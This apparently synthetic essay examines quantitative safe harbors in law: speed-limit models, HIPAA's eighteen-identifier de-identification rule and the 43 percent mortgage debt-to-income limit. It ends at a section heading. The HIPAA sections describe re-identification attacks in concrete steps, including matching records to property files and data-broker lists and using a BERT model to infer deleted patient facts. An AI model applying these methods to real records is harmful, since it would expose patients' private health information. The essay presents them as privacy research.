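# Quantitative safe harbors in technology regulation and their use for AI

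## What a quantitative safe harbor is and how firms respond to one

A quantitative safe harbor is a legal rule under which meeting a stated number counts as compliance with a vaguer duty, or protects from liability for breaching it. The vaguer duty is usually a standard, which is worded generally, such as "reasonable care", and which a court or regulator applies after the event. With a number, people know beforehand what will be enough. American law contains many such rules. A hospital may generally treat patient records as anonymous once it has removed eighteen listed identifiers, and for some years mortgage lenders were protected from certain lawsuits if, among other conditions, a borrower's debts took up no more than 43 percent of income. Lawmakers have begun to write numbers into rules for artificial intelligence, and a safe harbor for AI developers would need one too. Whether it could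 work depends largely on how firms respond to the number, and their response depends on the number's legal form and the cost of meeting it.

A provision's label does not reliably show whether it is a safe harbor. Davies (2026) points out in *Ebb and Flow in Safe Harbors* that Congress almost never labels a provision a "safe harbor": a search for the term in the United States Code returns only a handful of hits in the section titles but hundreds in the annotations beneath the sections. Judges and agencies mostly attach the label later. To classify a numerical threshold, one has to look at how the law treats people above and below it.

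### The legal forms

A law might require drivers on a road to travel at a reasonable speed. A legislature has several ways to add a number to that duty or replace it with one.

| Legal form | Wording for the road | At or below the number | Above the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Drive at a reasonable speed." | No number | No number |
| Safe harbor | "Driving at 55 mph or less is reasonable." | Lawful | Open: the standard decides |
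| Sure shipwreck | "Driving above 80 mph is unreasonable." | Open: the standard decides | Unlawful |
| Bright-line rule | "Driving is lawful up to 55 mph and unlawful above it." | Lawful | Unlawful |
| Mandatory limit | "No one may drive above 55 mph." | No breach of the limit, but other duties remain | Unlawful |
| Scope threshold | "These duties apply only to vehicles that can exceed 25 mph." | The duties do not apply | The duties apply |

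A driver going 62 mph is outside the 55 mph safe harbor, but the general standard still applies, so driving at that speed on a dry, empty road at noon may well be lawful. Under a bright-line rule at 55, it would be unlawful. A legislature can also combine a safe harbor at 55 with a "sure shipwreck" at 80, above which driving is always unlawful, so that courts apply the standard only to the speeds in between.

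A mandatory limit and a sure shipwreck look alike in the table, but a sure shipwreck identifies conduct that definitely violates a broader standard, whereas a mandatory limit is a separate duty that can exist without such a standard. For a driver deciding how fast to go, they have much the same effect. A scope threshold differs from all of these because crossing it is not a violation. A golf cart maker avoids the whole set of duties if it keeps its carts' top speed to 25 mph, and it can build faster carts if it complies with those duties.

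Safe harbors also differ in what they protect against. A driver who stays under 55 might avoid a fine but still be sued by an injured pedestrian. Some agencies promise only not to investigate, which is much weaker than a finding of compliance.

The strength of the protection also depends on the kind of presumption behind it. A presumption is a conclusion that the law draws from a fact, here that a driver at 50 mph was driving reasonably. If the presumption is conclusive, no evidence can defeat it, and the driver wins even on black ice. If it is rebuttable, the other side can still prove that 50 mph was unreasonable that night, but it has to bring the evidence. A presumption can also work against the driver. In Texas and California, exceeding a prima facie speed limit counts as unreasonable unless the driver shows that the speed was safe in the conditions. Strictly, a safe harbor is a conclusive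 presumption in favor of whoever meets the number, but many provisions called safe harbors offer weaker protection.

### Why lawmakers offer them

The standard account of the choice between rules and standards is *Rules versus Standards* (1992) by Louis Kaplow, an economist and legal scholar at Harvard. Kaplow distinguished the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while courts decide what a standard requires afterwards. Deciding in advance is expensive. To set a speed limit, for example, somebody has to study the road, the traffic and the accident records. But the lawmaker pays for that study once, while the cost of working out what a "reasonable" speed is recurs with every driver who takes advice and every case that reaches a court. Suppose setting the limit costs $2 million, and a dispute under the standard costs $20,000 more in lawyers and experts than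 a dispute about a speedometer reading. The savings would cover the cost of setting the limit at the hundredth dispute. For conduct that is rare or varies greatly from case to case, the savings may never cover the cost of making a rule.

Certainty has value apart from these savings, because a firm that cannot tell where a vague duty ends may give up activity that the law permits or risk breaking the law. A numerical limit is also easier to enforce, since an officer checking a driver's speed has to read only one instrument and does not have to weigh the weather, the traffic and the state of the tires.

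These arguments support numbers in general, and a plain rule would satisfy them. But a speed limit of 55 is too low for some conditions and too high for others. Stumpff Morrison (2013), in *Case Law, Systematic Law, and a Very Modest Suggestion*, compares the border of a sensible rule to a coastline, infinitely complicated at every scale, so that no drafter can trace it exactly. Stumpff Morrison suggests keeping a vague default standard and specifying outcomes only for the situations most likely to arise, a kind of case law written in advance. Cauble (2014), in *Safe Harbors in Tax Law*, explains safe harbors by comparing them with rules and standards, and groups them with rebuttable and irrebuttable presumptions as hybrids of the two. One of Cauble's examples is the law on political campaigning by tax-exempt organizations, where commentators had asked for more clarity. A charity that misjudges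 a vague line there can lose its exemption, so a cautious one may keep silent about matters it could lawfully discuss.

On Kaplow's logic, then, a safe harbor is the part of a rule that takes little work to write. The lawmaker settles the frequent, easy cases and leaves the unusual ones to the courts. This holds as long as people outside the harbor are actually judged by the standard and people inside it behave no worse than before, neither of which is guaranteed.

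### A model with three firms

Three delivery companies run vans under a legal standard that requires them to drive reasonably. Each year a court may find a company in breach, which costs it $1 million. The probability of this, and therefore the company's expected liability L, rises with its fleet's average speed: 2 percent ($20,000) at 48 mph, 5 percent ($50,000) at 55, 8 percent ($80,000) at 58 and 40 percent ($400,000) at 75. Faster vans deliver more parcels, so slowing down also costs money. With only this standard in place, one company has chosen an average speed of 75 mph, another 58 and the third 48.

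The legislature now announces a conclusive safe harbor at a threshold T of 55 mph. A company operating at a higher speed x compares the cost of slowing down to T with the liability L(x) it would avoid.

Slowing to 55 mph would cost the fast fleet $600,000 a year in lost deliveries and save it $400,000 in expected liability, so it stays out of the safe harbor. The middle fleet can slow by 3 mph for $45,000 and save $80,000, so it slows down. It had no reason to do so earlier, because under the standard the same step would have saved it only $30,000, cutting its expected liability from $80,000 to $50,000. The safe harbor adds L(T), here $50,000, to what every company above the threshold would save by slowing to it. Only companies that were within $50,000 of finding this worthwhile will slow down.

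The safe harbor has the awkward effect of making the slow fleet drive faster. Speeding up from 48 to 55 would earn the fleet another $25,000. Under the standard, that would also have raised its expected liability by $30,000, so it kept to 48. Inside the safe harbor, it has no liability at either speed, so it gains the full $25,000 by speeding up.

If expected liability equals expected harm to other road users (a generous assumption about courts), the three fleets together caused $500,000 of harm a year before the safe harbor. Afterwards the middle fleet causes $30,000 less and the slow fleet $30,000 more, so the total is unchanged. An official who looked only at speeds would miss this and see only that two of the three fleets now drive at exactly 55. Harm would fall if more companies were like the middle fleet and rise if more were like the slow one. The legislature could set a stricter threshold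 to limit how much slow fleets speed up, but lowering T also lowers L(T), which reduces the reward for moving to the threshold.

Economists use the term "bunching" for an unusual concentration of firms, loans or products just on the favorable side of a threshold. To measure it, they typically fit a smooth curve to the counts further from the threshold and calculate how far the observed count at the threshold exceeds the curve. A gap just above the threshold suggests that firms came down to it, while a thinning below suggests that they came up. Bunching is good evidence that firms respond to a threshold, but not that harm fell.

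In the University of Texas School of Law's *Safe Harbors Aren't Safe For All*, tax scholar Susan Morse gives an example of people moving toward a safe harbor's limit from both above and below. If the government tells lobbyists that it will not question spending of up to $10 on food and drink for an official, they will tend to spend exactly $10. A lobbyist who used to buy a $4 coffee moves in the wrong direction by spending more.

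*Safe Harbors, Sure Shipwrecks* (Morse 2016) argued that safe harbors and sure shipwrecks create different incentives even though both make the same standard more precise. In the example of the three fleets, suppose the legislature instead makes 55 a sure shipwreck, so that any company above it is certain to pay the $1 million and any company at or below it remains under the standard.

| Fleet | Speed under the standard | Expected liability there | Change in earnings from moving to 55 | Response to a safe harbor at 55 | Response to a sure shipwreck at 55 |
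|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 75 mph | $400,000 | −$600,000 | Stays at 75 | Slows to 55 |
| Middle | 58 mph | $80,000 | −$45,000 | Slows to 55 | Slows to 55 |
| Slow | 48 mph | $20,000 | +$25,000 | Speeds up to 55 | Stays at 48 |

The fast fleet now compares a cost of $1 million for keeping its speed with $650,000 for slowing to 55 (the lost deliveries plus the $50,000 of liability that remains), and it slows down. The slow fleet has no reason to change, because the standard still applies to it. The same number therefore changes the behavior of the worst company when it is a sure shipwreck and of the most careful company when it is a safe harbor. This is a strong argument for sure shipwrecks where the main worry is a few very dangerous actors. However, a badly chosen sure shipwreck condemns reasonable conduct, whereas the risk with a safe harbor is that it excuses unreasonable conduct.

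Weakening the protection does not necessarily help. Say the presumption at 55 is rebuttable and removes only a fifth of a company's expected liability. Slowing down would then cost the middle fleet $45,000 and leave it with $40,000 in expected liability. That total of $85,000 is more than the $80,000 it already faces, so it stays at 58. The slow fleet would earn $25,000 by speeding up and add only $24,000 to its expected liability, so it speeds up. With these figures, the slow fleet is the only one that responds, and it was the one driving most safely.

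### Less harm or a different measurement

The example so far has assumed that the recorded speed is the true speed. In practice a regulator sees a proxy, a quantity measured in place of the harm the law is meant to prevent. Here the harm is injury on the road, and the proxy is the average speed recorded by each van's tracking device. A company can lower that average by driving more slowly or by including the minutes a van spends idling in the depot.

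The middle fleet needs to lower its recorded average by 3 mph. Driving slower costs $45,000 and changing the device settings costs $5,000, so it changes the settings. The fast fleet found honest compliance too expensive, but it can adjust its devices for $60,000 and avoid $400,000 of liability, so it enters the safe harbor with its vans still traveling at 75 mph. If the slow fleet actually speeds up to 55 mph, all three companies have a recorded average of 55 mph, but total harm is $530,000, higher than before the legislature acted.

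Audits raise the expected cost of gaming. If inspectors catch one altered device in five and the penalty is $300,000, gaming costs the middle fleet $65,000 on average, and driving slower becomes cheaper. The fast fleet's cost rises to $120,000, which is still far below $400,000. An audit rate high enough to deter moderate offenders may therefore do little to deter the worst ones, who gain the most from a false reading.

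In general, a firm above a conclusive safe harbor picks the smallest of four amounts:

min { R, A + qF, L(x), E }

R is the cost of actually reducing the measured value to T, A is the cost of altering the measurement, q is the probability of detection, F is the penalty, L(x) is the expected liability of staying outside the safe harbor, and E is the earnings the firm gives up by abandoning the activity. If each further unit of reduction costs more than the last by either route, a firm will usually combine the two, up to the point where one more unit costs the same by either. Partial gaming should therefore be the usual case, and a fall in the measured value will overstate the fall in harm by an amount that outsiders cannot determine from that value alone.

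When R is smallest, the firm really complies, meeting the number by reducing the underlying harm. When A + qF is smallest, the firm games the rule by changing what is measured while the harm stays the same. Gaming can be legal. If the rule doesn't specify whether idling counts, for example, the depot trick breaks no law and F is zero.

Box-ticking arises when the safe harbor depends on a step or a document. Suppose that companies must also have every driver sign a speed policy. A company spends $2,000 collecting genuine signatures, and its drivers keep driving as they did before. The required step has no effect on the harm, even though no measurement is false.

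Exit means abandoning the activity, and it is the cheapest option when E is small. The earlier example of the fast fleet facing a sure shipwreck left out this option. If the route earns the fleet only $500,000 a year before liability, giving it up is better than paying $1 million or losing $650,000 by slowing down. A true safe harbor should not cause exit by itself, since a firm can always stay outside it and remain under the old standard. If firms leave after a safe harbor is introduced, someone is probably treating its number as a mandatory limit.

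The general problem with proxies is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", leaves open how bad the result is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, separate a weak law, under which pushing the metric too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) uses the same setup. Let G = M + ξ, where G is the goal, M is the metric and ξ is the discrepancy between them, and consider the average of G among cases where M exceeds some level m. If M stays positively correlated with G as m rises, and the average of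 G climbs to its maximum, there is no Goodhart effect. If the average of G sinks towards its minimum, the strong law holds. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome depends on the tail of ξ. Discrepancies with long tails, where very large errors are not especially rare, make the law more likely to hold. Intuitively, an extreme score can come from extreme merit or from an extreme error, and if large errors are common enough, most top scores will come from errors.

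These results concern a metric that someone pushes without limit, whereas a firm facing a safe harbor stops at T. The more modest result that applies here is that rewarding T changes the average harm among firms that measure at T. In the example, a recorded fleet average of 55 used to imply expected harm of $50,000. Once all three companies reach 55, two of them through the device settings, the average harm is about $177,000. A regulator who chose 55 based on a correct reading of the old accident data would still have been wrong about the effect.

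### People outside the harbor

The three companies chose their own speeds. But often an intermediary applies a safe harbor to other people, as an employer does to job applicants or a school district to its pupils. Morse (2025), in *The Truth About Safe Harbors*, argues that safe harbors quietly change the law in these cases. Formally, a safe harbor establishes only that conduct inside its boundary complies, but intermediaries may treat conduct outside it as illegal. An insurer that refuses to cover any van averaging more than 55 turns the safe harbor into a limit that the legislature never enacted, and the driver at 62 on the empty road loses a freedom that the standard had left intact.

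Monitoring costs are one reason for such rigidity. More than a million American employers use E-Verify, a federal database for checking whether a new employee may legally work. Using it protects them from penalties if the employee later turns out to be ineligible, so it works like a quantitative safe harbor without the number. The law allows other proof, such as a green card, but some employers may refuse anyone the database does not confirm, including people whose names have changed or been misspelled, because checking other documents takes time and training.

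Fear of an audit is another reason. In 2004 the Texas Education Agency told school districts that it would not flag their special education policies for audit if no more than 8.5 percent of their students were in special education. According to the University of Texas School of Law, the statewide share fell from 11.7 to 8.6 percent over the next decade. A before-and-after comparison cannot establish how many of the pupils left out of special education were entitled to it, but a statewide average that ended a tenth of a point from the audit threshold is hard to attribute to chance. The agency withdrew the policy in 2017, after a federal reprimand.

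Intermediaries also have several groups to please, and they tend to put the burden of compliance on the weakest. In the 1990s the federal Department of Education offered colleges a safe harbor under Title IX, the law against sex discrimination in education, if the ratio of women to men among their athletes was close to the ratio in the student body. Some colleges added places for women. Others cut men's wrestling and gymnastics teams, which had few powerful supporters, but "no one cut their football team", as Morse remarks. In terms of the model, cutting a wrestling team is a legal form of gaming, because it improves the ratio without allowing any more women to compete.

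Copyright law has a similar safe harbor, but without a numerical threshold. Online platforms in the United States gain protection from liability if, among other things, they take down material when a rightsholder complains, and some complainants misuse the procedure against lawful expression. In *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law*, Sag (2017) sees no easy metric for weighing the expression suppressed by this misuse against the lawful expression that the same safe harbors make possible. This is a fair caution against counting only what a safe harbor suppresses. E-Verify, too, presumably makes some employers more willing to hire than they would be under a duty to check with no safe harbor.

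People outside the safe harbor's boundary have limited remedies. They can often sue the intermediary, and are most likely to win if it broke another law in applying the safe harbor, as a Texas school district would by illegally refusing a child special education services. In some cases they can sue the government. Morse thinks harm to outsiders is not enough to invalidate a safe harbor, and that courts should strike one down only in certain situations, such as when it produces an illegal result that the lawmaker intended or controlled.

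## Health data: removing eighteen identifiers

The safe harbor for American health records is a list of identifiers to remove, with a few numerical thresholds. The Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) restricts what hospitals, insurers and their contractors may do with information about identifiable patients. Those restrictions end once the information counts as de-identified. A hospital can then share it with a university, sell it to a data company or post it online without getting the patients' consent or making recipients promise not to identify the patients.

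The underlying standard is vague. There must be "no reasonable basis to believe" that the information can identify an individual. The federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) sets out two ways to meet this standard in its *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*. Under expert determination, someone with suitable statistical training analyzes the data, concludes that the risk of an anticipated recipient identifying a patient is "very small", and documents the analysis. HHS gives no number for "very small". Under the Safe Harbor method, the organization removes eighteen categories of identifier and must have no "actual knowledge" that what remains could identify someone.

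A driver just above a 55 mph safe harbor can still argue that the speed was reasonable, but a hospital that leaves one listed identifier in place has no such argument. The Privacy Rule recognizes only these two methods, so the hospital must delete the identifier or find an expert. The expert may allow more detail than the list does, such as finer geography, if other fields are coarse enough to compensate.

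### One record through the list

Here is what Safe Harbor does to the record of Ellen Marsh, an invented patient.

| Field | Original record | Safe Harbor version |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Ellen Marsh | Removed |
| Address | 18 Birch Street, Minneapolis, Minnesota 55407 | Minnesota, 554 |
| Date of birth | June 14, 1978 | 1978 |
| Hospital stay | March 3 to 9, 2026 | 2026 |
| Medical record number | 4471902 | Removed |
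| Sex and ethnic origin | Female, Hispanic | Unchanged |
| Occupation | High school teacher | Unchanged |
| Diagnosis | Lupus | Unchanged |
| Doctor's note | Sister Joan drove her in. Keeps racing pigeons. | Sister drove her in. Keeps racing pigeons. |

The ZIP code keeps its first three digits because the area they cover has more than 20,000 people. In the 2000 census, 17 three-digit areas had 20,000 people or fewer, so their residents' codes had to be changed to 000. Dates keep only the year, and a year that indicates an age over 89 must also be removed. If Marsh had been 93, the record would give her age as 90 or older and her year of birth as 1936 or earlier.

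It is harder to tell whether the hospital must remove the fact that Marsh keeps racing pigeons. The last of the eighteen categories is a catch-all for any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. HHS gives the example of a patient whose listed occupation is president of the state university. Keeping racing pigeons is unusual but probably not unique, so even though a neighbor who read the record might recognize Marsh at once, the hospital can leave the detail in unless it has "actual knowledge" that it would identify her. HHS interprets that term narrowly, as clear and direct knowledge, and says a hospital does not have it merely because it has read studies on how to re-identify patients.

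### Where the 20,000 came from

An attack by Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, shaped the list. In 1997 she paid $20 for the voter roll of Cambridge, Massachusetts, and compared it with hospital data on state employees that included full birth dates, sex and five-digit ZIP codes but no names. Only one voter matched the record of the governor, William Weld.

The voter roll alone did not make the match certain. Barth-Jones (2012) pointed out in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* that the roll covered only about 55 percent of Cambridge residents, so an unregistered man with the same birthday could have been living nearby. Using the number of 50-year-old men in Weld's ZIP code, Barth-Jones estimated a 62 percent chance that nobody else there shared Weld's birthday. News coverage of Weld collapsing at a graduation ceremony and going to the hospital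 made the identification secure.

HHS's 1999 proposal allowed no geographic unit smaller than a state, which would have made most disease mapping impossible. After researchers objected, HHS settled on three-digit ZIP areas with more than 20,000 people. *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor* (Krzyzanowski and Manson, 2022) traces the reasoning behind that number. The Census Bureau was then using a minimum of 100,000 people for its own releases of individual records. HHS chose a lower threshold based on two simulation studies. One suggested that larger populations added little protection beyond about 20,000 people if the data contained only six demographic variables. HHS said it believed that few such variables would remain after the deletions.

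The rule does not ensure that this belief is true. *Patient Privacy in the Era of Big Data* notes that the list omits age, gender, ethnic origin and occupation, the demographic facts that clinical studies use most. In the other simulation study, nine variables made 25 percent of records unique in a population of 25,000, and dropping occupation alone cut that to 10 percent. Whether the threshold of 20,000 is adequate therefore depends on the contents of columns that the rule mostly does not restrict.

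### Attempts to identify people

Early estimates suggested that the risk of re-identification under Safe Harbor was low. Sweeney calculated from the 1990 census that year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code uniquely identify about 0.04 percent of Americans, compared with 87 percent for full date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) describes a test on actual records that HHS later commissioned. The testers correctly identified 2 people among 15,000 Safe Harbor records, or 0.013 percent.

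Benitez and Malin (2010), in *Evaluating re-identification risks with respect to the HIPAA privacy rule*, estimated the risk state by state. They assumed an attacker who knew the year of birth, sex and race of everyone in a state, and used census tables to work out how many people would be the only one with their combination. If n people are spread evenly over b possible values, the expected number who have a value to themselves is

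n × (1 − 1/b)^(n − 1)

In a group of 200 people of the same age, sex and race in one county, about 116 would have a birthday that nobody else in the group shares. If the data give only the year of birth, none of them can be singled out by birth date, which is why the list restricts dates so strictly.

For Safe Harbor data, Benitez and Malin report that between 0.01 and 0.25 percent of a state's population would be unique, though their detailed result for Ohio, 0.0003 percent, falls below that range. The range was 10 to 60 percent for a "limited dataset", which may keep full dates and counties but is available only to recipients who sign a contract. They also estimated the cost of an attack that used real voter rolls. In North Carolina the roll was free and would yield an expected 1,431 identifications from Safe Harbor data on the whole state. In West Virginia an attacker would pay $17,000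 for one identification. The protection patients get from the same deletions therefore depends on what their state publishes about voters.

All these studies matched people on basic demographics. Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues (2017), in *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data*, also used other fields. Their data came from a 2006 study of air and dust in 50 Californian homes. The data were not medical records and HIPAA did not cover them, but the team redacted them to the Safe Harbor standard to test how much protection it would give. One group of researchers held the participants' names, and a second group tried to work them out.

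The attackers first sorted the records into three communities, using statistics from the study's own publications. For one of these, Atchison Village, they bought the county's property tax file for $35 and matched its 450 homes to the records by floor area and number of rooms. A commercial data broker supplied the names of 1,290 adults who had lived at those addresses. The attackers compared these adults with the records by year of birth, sex, ethnicity and approximate move-in date, guessing sex and ethnicity from the names where necessary. They found 11 unique matches, correctly naming 8 of the 32 participants in the village. For 15 of the 32, they had the right name in a group of fewer than five candidates.

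The attack produced nothing reliable in the other two communities, which had 18 participants between them. One was a rental complex of near-identical units whose tenants moved often. For the other, the attackers had to use housing details recorded at least seven years after the study, when some of the homes had probably changed. Even in Atchison Village, the attackers named only 1 of the 32 when the data gave birth years in bands of ten or twenty years, which Safe Harbor does not require.

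Language models have since made another kind of attack practical, in which the attacker infers the deleted facts from the surrounding text. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, through a standard program for deleting identifiers. They trained a language model on most of the patients to predict six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether their neighborhood was richer or poorer than the median, and the year and month of the note. A simulated attacker then used the model's predictions for the other patients to narrow down a list of the hospital's patients, and picked one at random from those left.

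At the best setting, the attacker had a 0.34 percent chance of picking the right patient, about 37 times the 0.0091 percent achieved by guessing the most common value of each fact. The researchers calculated this probability without identifying any actual patients. Some of their assumptions made the attack easier than it would be in practice. The attacker had a complete list of the patients and thousands of labeled notes for training, and two of the six facts, sex and year, are ones that hospitals may publish anyway. Other choices made the attack harder. The model, a version of BERT with 110 million parameters, was tiny by current standards, and a real attacker would search the web instead of picking at random. The real risk could therefore be higher or lower than the figure. Jiang and colleagues also apply it to the whole urban population of the United States to estimate that more than 800,000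 people are exposed, but a chance of success within one hospital's patient list does not carry over to a search among hundreds of millions of people.

In the same study, removing the identifiers only slightly reduced the model's ability to predict which borough a patient lived in. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the model scored 82.8 using the original notes, 78.4 using the de-identified notes, and 58.6 using the diagnosis alone.

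### A fixed list and improving attacks

The percentages in these studies do not all measure the same thing. Some are the share of people who are unique in a population, others are the share of people correctly named, and the language model figure is the average success rate of a guess. Still, much of the gap between 0.013 percent and 25 percent comes from the extra fields. If 3,000 women born in 1978 live in Ellen Marsh's three-digit ZIP area, none of them is unique by sex, year of birth and ZIP code. Four more facts with ten equally common values each would create 10,000 possible combinations. By the formula above, about 2,200 of the 3,000 women would then have a combination that none of the others shared. Real characteristics are less evenly spread, so the true number would be lower, but still far above zero.

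A unique record does no harm until somebody has a second file that links the same facts to a name. Such files were much rarer when HHS wrote the list. Sweeney and colleagues note that the hundreds of data brokers now selling personal information did not exist then, and that property records were not readily available electronically. Medical facts have also spread beyond HIPAA, which did not cover about half of the more than 2,000 flows of health data that Sweeney's group mapped in earlier work. An attacker with a marketing list of people who have lupus could start from Marsh's diagnosis. The record may not even need to contain the matching fact, since a language model can estimate it from the rest.

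The list has stayed the same for more than twenty years, and only its ZIP provision updates automatically, because it refers to the latest census. Expert determination adapts better to change, since some experts expect computing power and outside data to grow and so issue certificates that expire after a set time. The "actual knowledge" condition might have helped Safe Harbor adapt too, but under HHS's reading a hospital may know all the research described here and go on releasing data as before. The list would protect patients less each year even if every hospital applied it in good faith, which distinguishes this problem from Goodhart's law, where a measure fails because people aim at it.

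### The case for keeping it

A hospital clerk can apply the list to a table without a statistician, and the hospital knows beforehand that it will be safe from penalties, which can reach $250,000 and ten years in prison for knowingly disclosing patient data. Researchers get data they could not otherwise use. El Emam and colleagues warn that if lawmakers gave up on de-identification, researchers might have to ask for consent, which would bias their samples because people who agree differ from those who refuse. Or data holders might share more records with the names still on them. That is a serious risk because ordinary breaches of identified records are common. Between September 2009 and the end of 2010, they exposed the records of 7.8 million American patients.

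Defenders also dispute the evidence that re-identification is easy. When El Emam and colleagues reviewed 14 published attacks, the average success rate was 26 percent, but most of the attacks were on small datasets or on data that had not been properly de-identified. Only two of the 14 involved data that met an existing standard, and only one of those, the HHS test with its rate of 2 in 15,000, involved health data. Attacks on large databases rarely identified more than a small share of the records. Barth-Jones adds that attackers almost never have a complete register of the population, so many of their apparently unique matches will be wrong.

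The household study is open to the same criticism. Its 25 percent rate comes from 32 people in one village, where the attackers had an accurate property file, and hospitals do not usually record how many bathrooms a patient has. Over all 50 participants, the rate was 16 percent. Neither rate should be applied to hospital patients in general. But the list can still leave patients identifiable in small or unusual samples, because Safe Harbor has no minimum size for a dataset. A small rural hospital can publish a compliant file, and anyone who knows where the hospital is can guess most patients' full ZIP codes. If it publishes a new file every day, readers also know the dates of the visits. The evidence supports the defenders for a large table with few columns, but compliance with the list is a poor guide to the risk for doctors' notes or detailed records on a few hundred people.

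### How data holders responded

Data holders seem to have overwhelmingly chosen the list. Krzyzanowski and Manson call it the de facto standard and say that organizations seldom use expert determination, because its requirements are vague and it places a heavy burden on the expert who signs. They give no counts, and neither does HHS's guidance. If they are right, most holders preferred a method they could be certain would comply to one that might have suited their data better.

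Numerical thresholds often lead to bunching just past the limit, but hospitals cannot design areas with 20,001 people because the postal service draws the ZIP areas. In 2020 the average three-digit area had about 397,000 residents, nearly twenty times the minimum, so maps based on these areas lose a lot of geographic detail. Krzyzanowski and Manson cite a study of mask distribution in a pandemic, which found that planning by three-digit area would have left health workers in some communities with too many masks and others with too few. They also found that researchers interpreted the rule differently. Some shared less data than it allowed, while others merged five-digit areas until they reached 20,000 people, which does not comply.

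Even literal compliance is difficult with free text. According to *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), developers of de-identification software have long preferred to delete too much, because a missed identifier is a privacy breach and an unnecessary deletion only removes some clinical content. The software still misses many identifiers. In one comparison, cited in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026), a model trained on one collection of notes found only 39 percent of the names in another hospital's nursing notes, while older dictionary-based tools found 97 percent. A hospital can therefore wrongly believe that it is inside the safe harbor.

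Deleting the identifiers serves the rule's purpose to a degree, since it removes the easiest way to find a patient. But the rule gives data holders no incentive to go beyond the list. In the household study, replacing exact birth years with bands cut the number of people named from 8 to 1, but a hospital that does this gets no extra legal protection and ends up with less useful data. Some holders may release more than they would have under the vague standard alone, just as the slow van fleet sped up to 55 mph. Nobody appears to have measured whether this happened.

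People also use the list for data that HHS never designed it for. University ethics boards sometimes use it as a benchmark for research outside medicine, and health researchers in Canada have adopted it although HIPAA does not bind them. HIPAA did not apply to the records of air and dust in Californian homes either, but the researchers wondered whether following its list would be enough.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns actual harm. Researchers carried out 11 of the 14 attacks in the 2011 review, to show or test a risk rather than exploit it. A company or blackmailer who identified patients would have strong reason to keep it secret, so the small number of known victims is weak evidence that few exist. There is also no good comparison of how often outsiders identified patients before and after the rule took effect.

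Sweeney and colleagues would replace the list with a mathematical guarantee. One option is k-anonymity, which requires every record to look the same as a certain number of others. If k is 10, an attacker has at best a one in ten chance of picking the right person. A legislature could write such a number into a safe harbor, which would then reflect how distinctive the records in a particular dataset are. But somebody would have to decide which fields an attacker could match, since records that agree on age and ZIP code may still differ in diagnosis or hobby. HHS has declined to set a general value for k, saying the right value depends on who will receive the data.

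## Mortgages: the 43 percent debt-to-income limit

American mortgage lending provides better evidence than health data does of how firms respond to a safe harbor. One condition of the mortgage safe harbor was a limit on the debt-to-income ratio, which lenders calculated for each borrower, and economists have loan records from before and after the rule took effect.

Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, many lenders made loans without properly checking whether borrowers could afford them. Congress responded in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 with a standard that requires lenders to determine, reasonably, in good faith and from verified documents, that the borrower has a reasonable ability to repay. Lenders must consider income, employment, debts and credit history, among other things, but the Act does not specify how much weight to give each, so a lender can do all the checks and still not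 know whether a court would agree with its conclusion.

The Act therefore created the "qualified mortgage", a loan that the law presumes to meet the standard, and left part of the definition to a new agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Under the rules that took effect in January 2014, a qualified mortgage could not run for more than 30 years, let the debt grow over time, or have interest-only or balloon payments. Upfront points and fees generally could not exceed 3 percent of the loan. The borrower's total monthly debt payments could be no more than 43 percent of gross monthly income.

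The strength of the presumption depended on the loan's price. According to the CFPB's *Qualified Mortgage Definition Under the Truth in Lending Act (Regulation Z)* (2020), the presumption was conclusive if the loan's annual percentage rate was less than 1.5 percentage points above the average prime offer rate, a benchmark for what low-risk borrowers pay. For more expensive loans it was rebuttable, so only the cheaper qualified mortgages were in a safe harbor in the strict sense.

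### One household on both sides of the line

Suppose a household has a gross income of $12,000 a month. It pays $900 a month on a car and student loans and will pay $1,000 a month in property tax and insurance. It wants to borrow $680,000 for 30 years at a fixed 4.2 percent, which costs $3,325 a month. These payments total $5,225, or 43.5 percent of income, so the loan does not qualify. There are several ways to bring the ratio down to 43 percent.

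| Loan | Monthly debt payments | Monthly income | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $680,000, fixed at 4.2 percent | $5,225 | $12,000 | 43.5% |
| $665,000, fixed at 4.2 percent | $5,152 | $12,000 | 42.9% |
| $680,000, fixed, with another $200 of income documented | $5,225 | $12,200 | 42.8% |
| $680,000, adjustable, assessed at 3.2 percent | $4,841 | $12,000 | 40.3% |

Borrowing $15,000 less reduces the household's debt, but if the household uses up its savings to do so, it will have less to fall back on. Documenting income it already had changes only the paperwork. The adjustable-rate loan lowers the ratio most, but the debt is the same and the payments may rise later.

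If the loan stays at 43.5 percent, the borrower can sue for damages within three years by claiming that the lender failed to assess ability to repay. The borrower can also raise the claim at any time as a defense against foreclosure. *Regulating Household Leverage* (DeFusco, Johnson and Mondragon, 2019) cites CFPB estimates that damages would average almost $30,000 in a suit within the three years and over $50,000 in a foreclosure case, plus both sides' legal costs. But the CFPB thought that few borrowers would sue, and put the expected cost at only 0.12 to 0.40 percent of the loan, or roughly $800 to $2,700 for this household. No borrower had yet brought such a suit when the paper was written.

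### Comparing jumbo loans with the rest of the market

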